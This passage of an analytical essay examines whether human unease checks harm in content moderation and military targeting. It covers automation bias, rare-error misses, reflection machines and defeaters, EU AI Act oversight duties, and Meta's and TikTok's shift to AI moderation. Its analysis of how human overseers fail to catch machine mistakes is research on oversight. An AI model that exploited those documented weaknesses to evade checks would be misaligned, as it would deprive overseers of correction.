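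Mood after a task, like long-term distress, is a poor measure of unease about a particular item. Blurring could make Dana's shift easier without stopping her from noticing that something was wrong with the stairwell clip. An experimenter would need to ask reviewers how uneasy each item made them.

A better experiment would change what people feel without changing what they can see. Lee and colleagues came close when they left the crash videos unaltered and put pleasant ones, such as landscapes and baby animals, in between. Only one of the ten negative emotions, irritability, rose in this group. People in this group got 21.1 of 30 answers right, compared with 22.4 for people who saw no pleasant videos and 13.2 for people who saw cartoons. So the cartoons probably made people less accurate by hiding details, and distress doesn't seem to matter much for this task. But people can count cars without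 feeling anything, so the experiment would be more relevant if they had to judge whether one of the drivers had meant to crash.

The adjustable blur is the other encouraging case, because people using it expected less exhaustion and were just as accurate. This suggests employers can relieve some of the strain without making reviewers worse at recognising obvious pornography and gore. But rules and software already handle that material fairly well, and unease is supposed to help with the less obvious cases.

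### Correct verdicts and perceived severity

In the HateBuffer experiment, softening comments did not clearly change what people deleted, but people who saw the softened versions rated the hateful comments 0.28 to 0.38 points less severe on a five-point scale. The lower ratings may not matter if a platform only needs to decide whether to delete a comment, but they matter a great deal if it also uses severity to decide what happens next.

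Severity already affects which posts human reviewers see. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), software ranks posts for human review by how fast they are spreading, how severe the harm is and how likely they are to break the rules. Meta lists the same three factors and defines severity as how likely a post is to lead to harm. In VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, a Facebook product manager said the company expected to automate more decisions about less severe violations.

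This ranking happens before a reviewer sees the post, so softening the material doesn't affect it directly. Softening could affect it indirectly if the company used reviewers' ratings to train the ranking software, and would certainly matter where reviewers themselves decide which cases to pass to a specialist.

Suppose Dana removes 100 clips and scores each for severity, and her employer sends every clip scored 4 or 5 to a team that can contact the police. From the originals, she gives ten clips a 2, twenty a 3, forty a 4 and thirty a 5, so the average is 3.9 and the team gets 70 clips. Now suppose blurring lowers her score by one point for 35 of the clips. The average falls to 3.55, about the same drop as in the HateBuffer experiment. If all 35 were originally 4s, the team gets only 35 clips. If they were the thirty 5s and five of the 3s, the team still gets 70. Dana removes all 100 clips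 either way, so an employer who checked only her verdicts would not notice that, in the first case, half the urgent clips no longer reached the team.

A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because Park and colleagues had no independent measure of how severe the comments were. People who read a paraphrase may have rated its milder words correctly, but the person under attack will read the original. On the other hand, vivid detail can distort judgement, as it did when colour photographs made mock jurors more willing to convict. If blood makes Dana score a minor injury as a 5, seeing it in greyscale might correct her score. A platform that knows which details matter for severity could leave those visible and soften the rest.

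Letting reviewers see the original on request solves only part of the problem. The HateBuffer users who could reveal the original words still gave lower severity ratings than people who saw them from the start. Some checked everything because they felt responsible for the decision, but one revealed the original insults only twice in the session because it was less stressful not to look. Reviewers with a quota would have even more reason not to reveal the original words.

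### Reviewers who would question the rule

In most of these experiments, an answer was correct if it matched a label the researchers had already settled on. Lewitzka and colleagues asked participants whether each image broke the rules and, if so, which of seven policies. This task resembles the job reasonably well, but it gives participants no way to say that a policy is wrong or that a new one is needed.

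Imagine that a platform allows people to film strangers in public, and a reviewer named Dana gets a series of clips in which teenagers wake a homeless man by shouting and laugh at his confusion. Nobody touches him, so the correct verdict is "leave up". Dana sees his face, and after leaving the clips up, she writes to the policy team that the rule should protect people who have nowhere else to go. Her colleague Tom, who sees only a blurred figure on a bench, also leaves the clips up but doesn't write to the policy team. They both score 100% for accuracy, and Dana would have scored lower than Tom if she had removed the clips in protest. The policy team might have good reasons to reject her suggestion, but if every reviewer sees the blurred version, the team may never receive such a suggestion.

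An experimenter who recorded such objections would still need far more decisions than these studies collected. In the first experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues, 309 people made 9,888 judgements. If reviewers raise one worthwhile objection per 10,000 items, that experiment would produce about one, which is too few to compare three formats.

Softening could also help reviewers question rules. Some HateBuffer users said it kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions, while one person who read the original comments began to wonder whether some baseball players had done something wrong. If softening also slows desensitisation, a shielded reviewer might object less readily than an unshielded one in her first week but more readily in her eighth month. A session of about 20 minutes is too short to show this.

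A large platform could test this by randomly assigning 100 moderators to see original material and 100 to see softened material. If each moderator reviewed 1,000 items a day for ten working days, each group would make a million decisions. At one worthwhile objection per 10,000 items, the group that saw the originals would raise about 100. A drop to 60 in the other group would be hard to attribute to chance, provided that the people judging which objections were worthwhile didn't know which group had raised them.

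## What is lost when a machine reviews first?

A machine that judges each item first may influence even a reviewer who sees every item unblurred. Dana's software suggests "leave up" before she starts watching the stairwell clip, and it is right about 95% of the clips in her queue, so she has good reason to trust it. That trust could make her watch less closely, or stop her from acting when something bothers her. On the largest platforms, the clip may never reach Dana, because the machine's decision stands unless somebody complains.

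### Following the machine, or its silence

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite available evidence against it. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who lets the plane drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot gives no warning, although the altimeter shows the problem. If Dana's software wrongly labels the stairwell clip "leave up" and she agrees, she makes an error of commission. If the software only highlights suspicious clips, and she skims past this one because it isn't highlighted, she makes an error of omission.

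In a classic 1992 experiment, pilots in a simulator had to deal with an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of them followed it, while 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In a 2023 experiment with mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system, but in an earlier study experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices, so experience isn't a dependable protection.

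Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people don't look at the contrary evidence, and strong when they see it and follow the machine anyway. They are mainly interested in who is to blame, but the distinction also matters for unease. If Dana's bias is weak, she presses "leave up" before the clip ends, never sees the fourth boy's face and feels nothing, so the claim fails at its first condition, that unease arises. If her bias is strong, she sees his face and feels uneasy, but presses "leave up" because the software is usually right. The claim then fails at its fourth condition, that unease leads to action. Making her watch the whole clip would help only with the weak bias.

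In a 2017 experiment, 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. When its advice was wrong, errors of omission rose by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% on simple tasks, compared with having no advice. This was partly because the students checked less of the information that could have exposed the mistake, which suggests weak bias.

The evidence for strong bias is more recent. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the pathologist adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38 the pathologist had been right and the AI wrong. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the errors larger.

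Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a bigger effect in a game where players saw a stranger's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

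### Did anyone feel uneasy and defer?

None of these experiments asked participants whether they felt uneasy when they accepted the machine's answer. Rosbach and colleagues didn't account for how confident the pathologists were in their own estimates, so some may have changed their answers because they were unsure. Klingbeil's players had at least said they strongly expected to be let down, but a person can expect to lose a game without feeling that anything is morally wrong.

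An employer could measure this by having reviewers record any unease before they see the machine's suggestion, much as the Belgian doctors recorded their gut feelings before seeing test results. Suppose the software wrongly suggests "leave up" for 50 clips. Dana records unease at 30 of them, but challenges only ten after seeing the suggestion. The hit rate is 60% for her unease and 20% for her final verdicts. An employer who saw only the verdicts might conclude that she had little to add and replace her, when in fact she had sensed a problem with many of the clips she didn't challenge.

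### When is it sensible to defer?

A person who follows a more reliable machine isn't necessarily biased. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people, and say that trust becomes excessive when it goes beyond what the system's reliability warrants. By that standard, Dana should often defer. She feels uneasy at 125 of her 1,000 clips, and the software is right about 95 of them. Her options have very different results:

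| What Dana does with the 125 clips that make her uneasy | Wrong verdicts in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Follows the software every time | 50 |
| Overrules the software every time | 115 |
| Passes them to a second reviewer who is always right | 20 |

If Dana could only agree or overrule, agreeing would produce fewer mistakes. Overruling would still be better if a missed beating did more than about three times as much harm as a wrongly removed wrestling video, because she would catch 30 beatings and remove 95 harmless clips. But the chance that the software is wrong rises from 5% to 24% when she feels uneasy, and she wastes that information if she can't ask for a second look.

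Jovchevski and colleagues also object on moral grounds to deferring to the system when the stakes are high. They argue that an overseer in a life-or-death decision owes a justification based on the facts of the case, and that "the system is usually right" is not enough. In their view, a mistake by a person who defers despite contrary evidence is more troubling than the same mistake by a machine given full authority.

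This seems too strong, because a system's track record is evidence about the current case. Their argument works better when the overseer knows something that makes the track record less relevant. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data included too few gig workers, so he should trust it less for this applicant than for others. Similarly, if Dana knows that her software relies heavily on captions, she can infer little from its overall accuracy about whether it is right about a beating with "prank" in the caption.

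People also defer for reasons other than trust. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because the tools made decisions less risky for the judges and lawyers themselves. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of one American system risk being labelled overprescribers. If Dana has to write a paragraph every time she disagrees with the software and nothing when she agrees, she may keep quiet even when she doesn't trust it.

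Training reviewers to distrust machines in general wouldn't be safe either. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it clearly outperforms them. Some apparent automation bias is also really a shortage of time. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which people couldn't reasonably have checked, such as the reported approval of military targets in a few seconds. By the same reasoning, if a moderator had seven seconds per item, we would blame whoever set her quota rather than her.

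### Why do people miss rare mistakes?

The experiment with rows of discs suggested that people will miss a larger share of a machine's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured the effect of rarity by asking people to search for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

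People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and may also demand stronger evidence before they report something. In later experiments with simulated luggage, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity mainly made people more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to distinguish it. That reluctance is partly sensible, because a faint shape is much more likely to be a gun if half of all bags contain one than if one in a hundred does. But reluctance is the wrong policy if missing a gun is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

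Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of the software's decisions and 20 of them are wrong. That is 2%, close to the low frequency in Wolfe's experiment. The two miss rates would have these results:

| Miss rate | How common targets were in the experiment | Wrong decisions missed (of 20) | Wrong decisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Half of the pictures | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| 30% | One picture in 100 | 6 | 14 |

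An employer who tested auditors on a practice set in which half the decisions were wrong would expect them to miss one or two of the 20 wrong decisions in the real queue, but they might miss six. Researchers often use such balanced sets because they need plenty of targets. In the HateBuffer experiment, for example, half the comments were hateful. Results from these sets may therefore make human review look better than it would be in a real queue.

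A more accurate machine still leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected, even though reviewers miss a larger share of mistakes when they are rare. If 500 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of the mistakes, 35 remain. If ten are wrong and reviewers miss 30%, three remain. The machine's mistakes fall by a factor of 50, but uncorrected mistakes fall by a factor of only about 12.

These figures come from a search for objects, and nobody knows whether they hold for moral judgements. Some of the misses may also have been slips, because Fleck and Mitroff found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Moderators may therefore miss less if they can reopen the last clip.

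If rarity makes Dana more reluctant to act, she may feel as uneasy as ever about the stairwell clip but dismiss the feeling because such clips are nearly always harmless. If rarity makes her stop looking early, she won't see the boy's face. Her employer could make mistakes less rare by planting some, but it would have to add 960 wrong decisions to the auditor's 1,000 to make half the total wrong. Occasional practice may be enough. In the luggage experiments, people kept detecting rare targets well if they sometimes had a brief session with frequent targets and feedback. But practicing with violent material would require someone to watch more of it.

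### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that interrupt people before they accept a machine's recommendation. One of them, a reflection machine, asks questions. In a hospital, it might ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation, point out that the patient is unusual, or ask about a less likely diagnosis. They think people are less likely to defer to it than to an ordinary recommendation because it gives no answer of its own.

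A defeater is a warning that gives the user a reason to doubt the system's verdict. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the verdict, while a rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different answer. If a system diagnoses condition A, a rebutting defeater might show blood results that fit condition B.

For the stairwell clip, a reflection machine could display a question for Dana about whether all four boys seem to have agreed to take part. An undercutting defeater could be a note that the software relied mostly on the caption, and a rebutting one could be the frame with the fourth boy's face. The frame would help if she hadn't watched to the end, and the question would help if she had noticed his face but needed help turning a vague feeling into an objection. However, if a program can identify the frame that matters, its developers may be able to use that ability to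 correct the verdict, which would leave Dana with less to add.

These tools take time. A ten-second question about each of 1,500 items would add more than four hours to a moderator's shift. An employer could limit the question to items the software classifies with low confidence, but that would leave out its high-confidence mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reflection machines don't suit decisions people must make within seconds, that users may come to treat the questions as a formality, and that too many defeaters would overwhelm them. The case for both tools is still mostly theoretical.

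A reflection machine could also include questions about feelings. Jovchevski and colleagues describe proposals for military versions that would explore an operator's emotional responses to a morally charged choice. In content moderation, adding a single question ("Does anything about this bother you?") to a random sample of items would let an employer measure how often reviewers feel uneasy and then agree with the machine's decision.

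Simpler remedies have a mixed record. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task. That is discouraging for moderators whose employers mainly measure speed. In some studies, explaining how a machine reached its answer made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

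### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

These duties don't yet apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, but left the oversight duties themselves unchanged. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time.

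Awareness of the bias may not help much, because an overseer may still lack the time to check. The power to override is more valuable. Article 14 doesn't say what grounds an overseer must have, so she could disregard a recommendation because it made her uneasy, though her employer might expect a stronger reason.

The article wouldn't protect most of the reviewers discussed so far. Annex III covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing but doesn't list ordinary content moderation, and the Act exempts military systems.

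A person "in the loop" must approve every decision, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when necessary. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or only monitored the system, and far less if the system ran without her. An employer who moves a reviewer from approving to monitoring may therefore take away most of her chances to notice a mistake without reducing her share of the blame.

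### Meta and TikTok replace their reviewers

Social media companies are going further and removing the reviewer from many decisions. In May 2025 Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas (WYSU, 2025). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was planning to rely less on moderators from outside companies such as Accenture. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta had replaced about half of its requests for human review and planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported that this would save billions of dollars annually. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models do better work.

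Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes than people. In its March announcement, the company said that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In one case, a system detected that somebody had taken over an account because a login from a new place was followed by a password change and profile edits. Taken alone, each of these would look harmless to a person.

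The stolen account wouldn't make a reviewer uneasy, because it has no visible victim and the evidence is a pattern in the data. For this kind of fraud, automation adds a signal that people never provided, so the machine's lack of feeling is no reason to object to it.

TikTok has also cut its moderation staff. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, Elton reports. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. If automated tools found more than 97% of them, other methods found at most about 5.6 million, or 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, the former TikTok moderator, says people protect the public from what the algorithm misses.

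TikTok's percentage can't show whether she is right, because it is a share of the videos TikTok removed and leaves out harmful videos that stay up. If the company dismissed all its moderators and nobody removed those 5.6 million videos, the automated share would rise to 100%.

### What do Meta's figures leave out?

Review can also improve on average while getting worse for some languages or types of rule. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 in English and 20 in Amharic, and a machine makes 47 in English and 40 in Amharic. The machine makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but twice as many in Amharic. Meta could show whether this is happening by publishing separate error figures for each language and type of rule.

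Meta also reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million. The percentage is a poor measure of how often Meta's removals are correct, because the denominator includes items nobody would consider removing, such as holiday photographs.

How Meta counts violations may matter more in the long run. It estimates how common they are by having reviewers label samples of content. On Instagram, the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity recently rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, so the actual amount of nudity may not have changed. The company has now begun using AI to help with these measurements.

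If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, they may make the same mistakes. One model could leave the stairwell clip up as a prank and another could classify it as harmless, and the published figures would show no error. People checking a sample may miss the beating too, but their weaknesses differ from the models'. Meta says experts will continue to oversee and evaluate its systems. Those experts will need to review items the models classify as harmless as well as the ones they flag.

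Past reviewers still have some influence over the new systems because Meta trains its models on their decisions, according to The Decoder. If unease led reviewers to remove certain clips, a model can learn to remove similar ones without feeling anything. But it learns only from what reviewers did, so when a moderator was troubled by a clip but left it up because the rule allowed it, the model learns to leave such clips up. Once most reviewers have gone, models will also have fewer new human decisions to learn from when new kinds of cruelty appear.

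### Disagreement between moderators

Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggle with nuance. Data from Reddit helps to show what nuance involves. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments in 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it.

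In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision. In most of these, the person restored something the bot had removed. Many of the bots' mistakes were crude. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics. A person needs to read the comment to correct that mistake, but doesn't need to feel anything about it. The logs end in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and a modern language model should avoid many such errors.

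Cases that human moderators disagree about are harder for language models to judge. Alipour and colleagues tested six models on cases from the logs, and the best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions and 0.51 on disputed ones. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best current models are well ahead of these six and may do better. The tested models also saw only the comment and the community's name, description and rules, whereas a human moderator can read the rest of the conversation. Disputed cases more often involved trolling, which may be impossible to recognise without knowing what the person was replying to.

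Even a better model with the whole conversation couldn't score perfectly, because some of these cases may have no settled answer. Alipour and colleagues counted the last decision as correct, but the last person to decide isn't always right. When one human moderator reversed another, the second had served 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, though 51 days is a small advantage among people who may have been moderating for years.

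Disagreement between reviewers is a useful warning. If Dana removes a clip and Tom restores it, their employer learns that the rule is unclear or that the case deserves more thought. A single model that decides the case once gives no such warning. The employer could ask several models and send the cases on which they disagree to a person, but models that learned from the same decisions may agree because of that shared training, even when the case is unclear. The employer would therefore lose independent opinions by replacing Dana and Tom, even if neither of them had felt uneasy.

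### Lost emotion, or lost context and appeals?

The Meta employees' complaints are mostly about language, context and access to someone who can help. According to Harrison Dupré, they think the systems have particular trouble with languages other than English and often remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that their teams no longer existed. An insider quoted by The Decoder said the models still remove or hide harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

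None of these people says that the machines lack feelings. They may not have thought to mention it, and a human reviewer's grasp of nuance may depend partly on emotion. But their main complaint is that Meta removes too much. Unease is poorly suited to preventing that, since a moderator rarely sees the person whose post she deletes, and she needs to understand a harmless joke in Tamil to avoid deleting it.

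Some of the criticism comes from employees whose jobs may be at risk, and Meta has an interest in defending the change, but their accounts can both be true. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system can work in a language and still misunderstand its jokes. Human moderation also had problems in some places. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* criticises the cuts to Meta's safety teams, but says that platforms in emerging markets already had too few staff, enforced their rules inconsistently and responded slowly or inadequately to appeals.

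Appeals could catch some of what reviewers used to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was already calling in 2020 for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). EU law also forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. But appeals are most useful to users who know that a platform has removed their post, and users whose posts have been quietly hidden may never find out.

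The loss may be more serious when people report something they want removed. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta has failed to remove AI-generated videos of child abuse and of the sexual abuse of girls and young women, even after users reported them. It isn't clear whether a machine or a person rejected those reports. Either way, users had recognised that the videos were wrong and told Meta, but the company didn't act.

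## Does distance from the victim remove a check on targeting?

An officer who approves a strike may be thousands of miles from the people it kills and see them only as shapes on a screen. Distance makes them less vivid to her, much as a filter makes a clip less vivid to a content moderator, although armies want distance mainly to keep their own people safe. Unlike the moderator, she is about to cause the harm herself. If seeing a victim makes people hesitate, distance could remove that hesitation where mistakes do the most harm.

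### Cummings's moral buffer

Mary Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a moral buffer that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do with it. The most obvious cause is physical distance, which Cummings expects to make people feel less accountable as it grows. American forces in Iraq could fire missiles from more than 1,000 miles away. Screens add what the military psychologist Dave Grossman calls mechanical distance, because the operator sees a video feed or a thermal image instead of a person. A cheerful design may make this worse, and Cummings criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a happy cartoon dog, since it might make planning people's deaths feel like a game.

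Other features affect who seems to be acting. A system that does a lot by itself and gives its operator little feedback can seem to have a will of its own. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers. People also tend to feel less responsible when many share a task, so Cummings suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision. This conflicts with armies' practice of adding approval steps as a safeguard.

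One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors, but she fears that overworked staff could come to treat its estimate as the decision and tell themselves that the computer turned off the life support.

These doctors may be standing beside the patient, so distance can't explain their detachment. The term "moral buffer" therefore seems to cover two effects. People may feel less for the victim, or they may feel just as much but hold something else responsible for the death. A clearer picture of the victim would help only with the first.

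Cummings offers little direct evidence for either claim. She doesn't test whether the cartoon dog changes anyone's decisions. She cites interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors, but the students weren't operating weapons. Grossman reports almost no refusals to fire from long range and a significant number among soldiers fighting hand to hand, but those soldiers may have held back out of fear as well as conscience.

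### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023) argue more broadly that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, make calm, systematic violence easier. Defenders of these weapons often say that a machine won't commit atrocities out of rage. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic.

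They borrow their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

- Authorization: people hand over their judgement to an authority. Renic and Schwarz think a machine that seems more rational than its operators can play this role.
- Routinization: the work becomes a series of procedures, so there are fewer moments at which anyone has to ask a moral question.
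- Dehumanization: the killers stop seeing their victims as people, and also lose the sense that they are making choices themselves.

In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to treat almost anyone in local clothing as an enemy. An intelligence source quoted by Renic and Schwarz said that analysts in the later American drone programme stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama said of the programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

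These examples also count against relying on human feeling, because people ran all of these systems and their feelings usually didn't stop the killing. Renic and Schwarz accept that people constantly fall short, though they argue that a person can at least recognise when to relent and an autonomous weapon can't. But a capacity that people hardly ever use may not save many lives. Suppose that officers misidentify the target in 200 of 10,000 strikes and relent in five of those 200, while a machine misidentifies 100 targets in the same number of strikes and never relents. The officers would attack 195 wrong targets, compared with 100 for the machine. The comparison is plausible, since Renic and Schwarz themselves cite research that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification.

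Their argument is more persuasive when the rules permit too much. If a commander counts every man of fighting age in a district as a target, a machine that follows the rule perfectly will kill many people who should have been left alone. Someone who sees what the rule leads to might challenge it, as Obama did. But Obama was president, and an uneasy analyst couldn't have reformed the programme alone.

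### Arkin on fear and anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that robots could eventually behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can also be built without the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes.

Arkin relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Losing a team member was also associated with more ethical violations. About 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

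The survey supports Arkin's claim about anger, though not conclusively, because heavy combat could make soldiers both angrier and more violent without the anger causing the violence. Its respondents had also been in danger, and the mistreatment it covers is very different from approving a target. An officer at a desk in Nevada doesn't fear for her life, so an army can get some of the calm that Arkin wants from robots by moving the person out of danger while leaving her in charge.

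Arkin also worries that drone operators half a world away engage in "numbed killing", and he cites Grossman's view that people who kill from far enough away can pretend that their victims aren't human. He agrees with Cummings about the effect of distance, but wants to restrain the technology because he doesn't expect people to restrain themselves.

His evidence is compatible with most of what Renic and Schwarz say, because he and they have different emotions in mind. Fear and anger at the enemy make a soldier more likely to shoot, while sympathy and the reluctance that Williams valued make him less likely to. A machine without emotions would lack both kinds. The survey shows some of what an army would gain by removing anger, but it didn't measure how often sympathy had held anyone back.

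The survey does give reason to doubt that people will object. Asked whether they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would. Many of them presumably thought such an act was wrong but would have kept quiet out of loyalty or fear. Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could report violations, which would replace part of the missing check.

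Some disasters have little to do with anyone's moral feelings. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Arkin attributes this partly to stress, which can lead people to fit new information to what they already believe. Cummings blames the display, which didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to calculate this by comparing readings during a battle, and they thought a climbing plane was diving towards them, a mistake that calmer or kinder sailors might also have made.

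### Milgram's experiments

The best-known experimental evidence about distance comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s he told volunteers to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner and 35% when he was out of contact. In his book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram describes four versions with 40 participants each:

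| How the participant experienced the learner | Obeyed to the maximum shock | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 65% | 35% |
| In another room, complaining and screaming | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 40% | 60% |
| In the same room, with the participant holding his hand on a shock plate | 30% | 70% |

Cummings's 70% is therefore the figure for touching the learner, and the figure for merely being in the same room is 60%.

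The second row is the most interesting for targeting. Hearing the learner scream and demand to be let out gave participants much better evidence that he was suffering, but only one more person out of 40 stopped early. Another nine stopped when he was in the room. This suggests that knowing about suffering restrains people less than seeing it, though a gap of nine is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

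Some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, and Gina Perry and colleagues concluded from Milgram's archives in 2020 that those who thought the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. If seeing the learner convinced some of the doubters, the difference between the second and third rows may reflect a stronger belief that the shocks were real as well as stronger sympathy. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that many participants continued because they identified with the scientific project, not because they obeyed blindly. An officer who believes in a campaign may likewise approve its targets willingly.

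A more basic limitation is that giving the maximum shock would have been wrong in every case if the shocks had been real. Without justified cases, the experiments can't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often people refuse to act when acting would be justified. They suggest that people are more reluctant to hurt someone they can see, but an army would need to know whether seeing the victim makes officers reject more mistaken strikes than justified ones.

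Milgram also varied how close the experimenter was to the participant. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. Moving the experimenter out of the room reduced obedience at least as much as bringing the victim into the room. This suggests that officers' freedom to refuse could matter as much as what they can see.

### Drone crews who watch for hours

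Drone crews are far from their targets but may see them in detail. They can follow a man for days, watch him with his children, and keep watching after the missile hits to count the dead. Their physical distance doesn't guarantee emotional distance. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that many accounts of drone warfare emphasise intimacy and psychological strain, and they place the dehumanisation mainly among policymakers.

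Simmons (2016), in the Wake Forest Law Review, describes post-traumatic stress disorder among drone pilots as widespread and presents autonomous weapons as a way to reduce it, but the figures are lower than that suggests. In a 2014 study, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria. Other research has found rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared medical records in 2013 and found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. Both groups have a reason to hide their symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them from flying.

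These studies measured crews' well-being after strikes, not whether distress had ever stopped one. Crews do call off attacks when a child walks into view, but their rules generally require that, so a cancelled strike isn't evidence that the crew's feelings stopped it. To test whether distress prevents strikes, a researcher would have to ask crews about their unease before each planned strike, then compare the strikes that went ahead with those that were called off.

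Two well-documented disasters show that watching people for hours does not always restrain a crew. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for several hours before American helicopters attacked them and killed as many as 23 civilians. Analysts in Florida watching the same video had reported seeing children. The military investigation found that the crew had played this down and left the commander on the ground without vital information. In August 2021, drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours before a strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. An Air Force review blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes.

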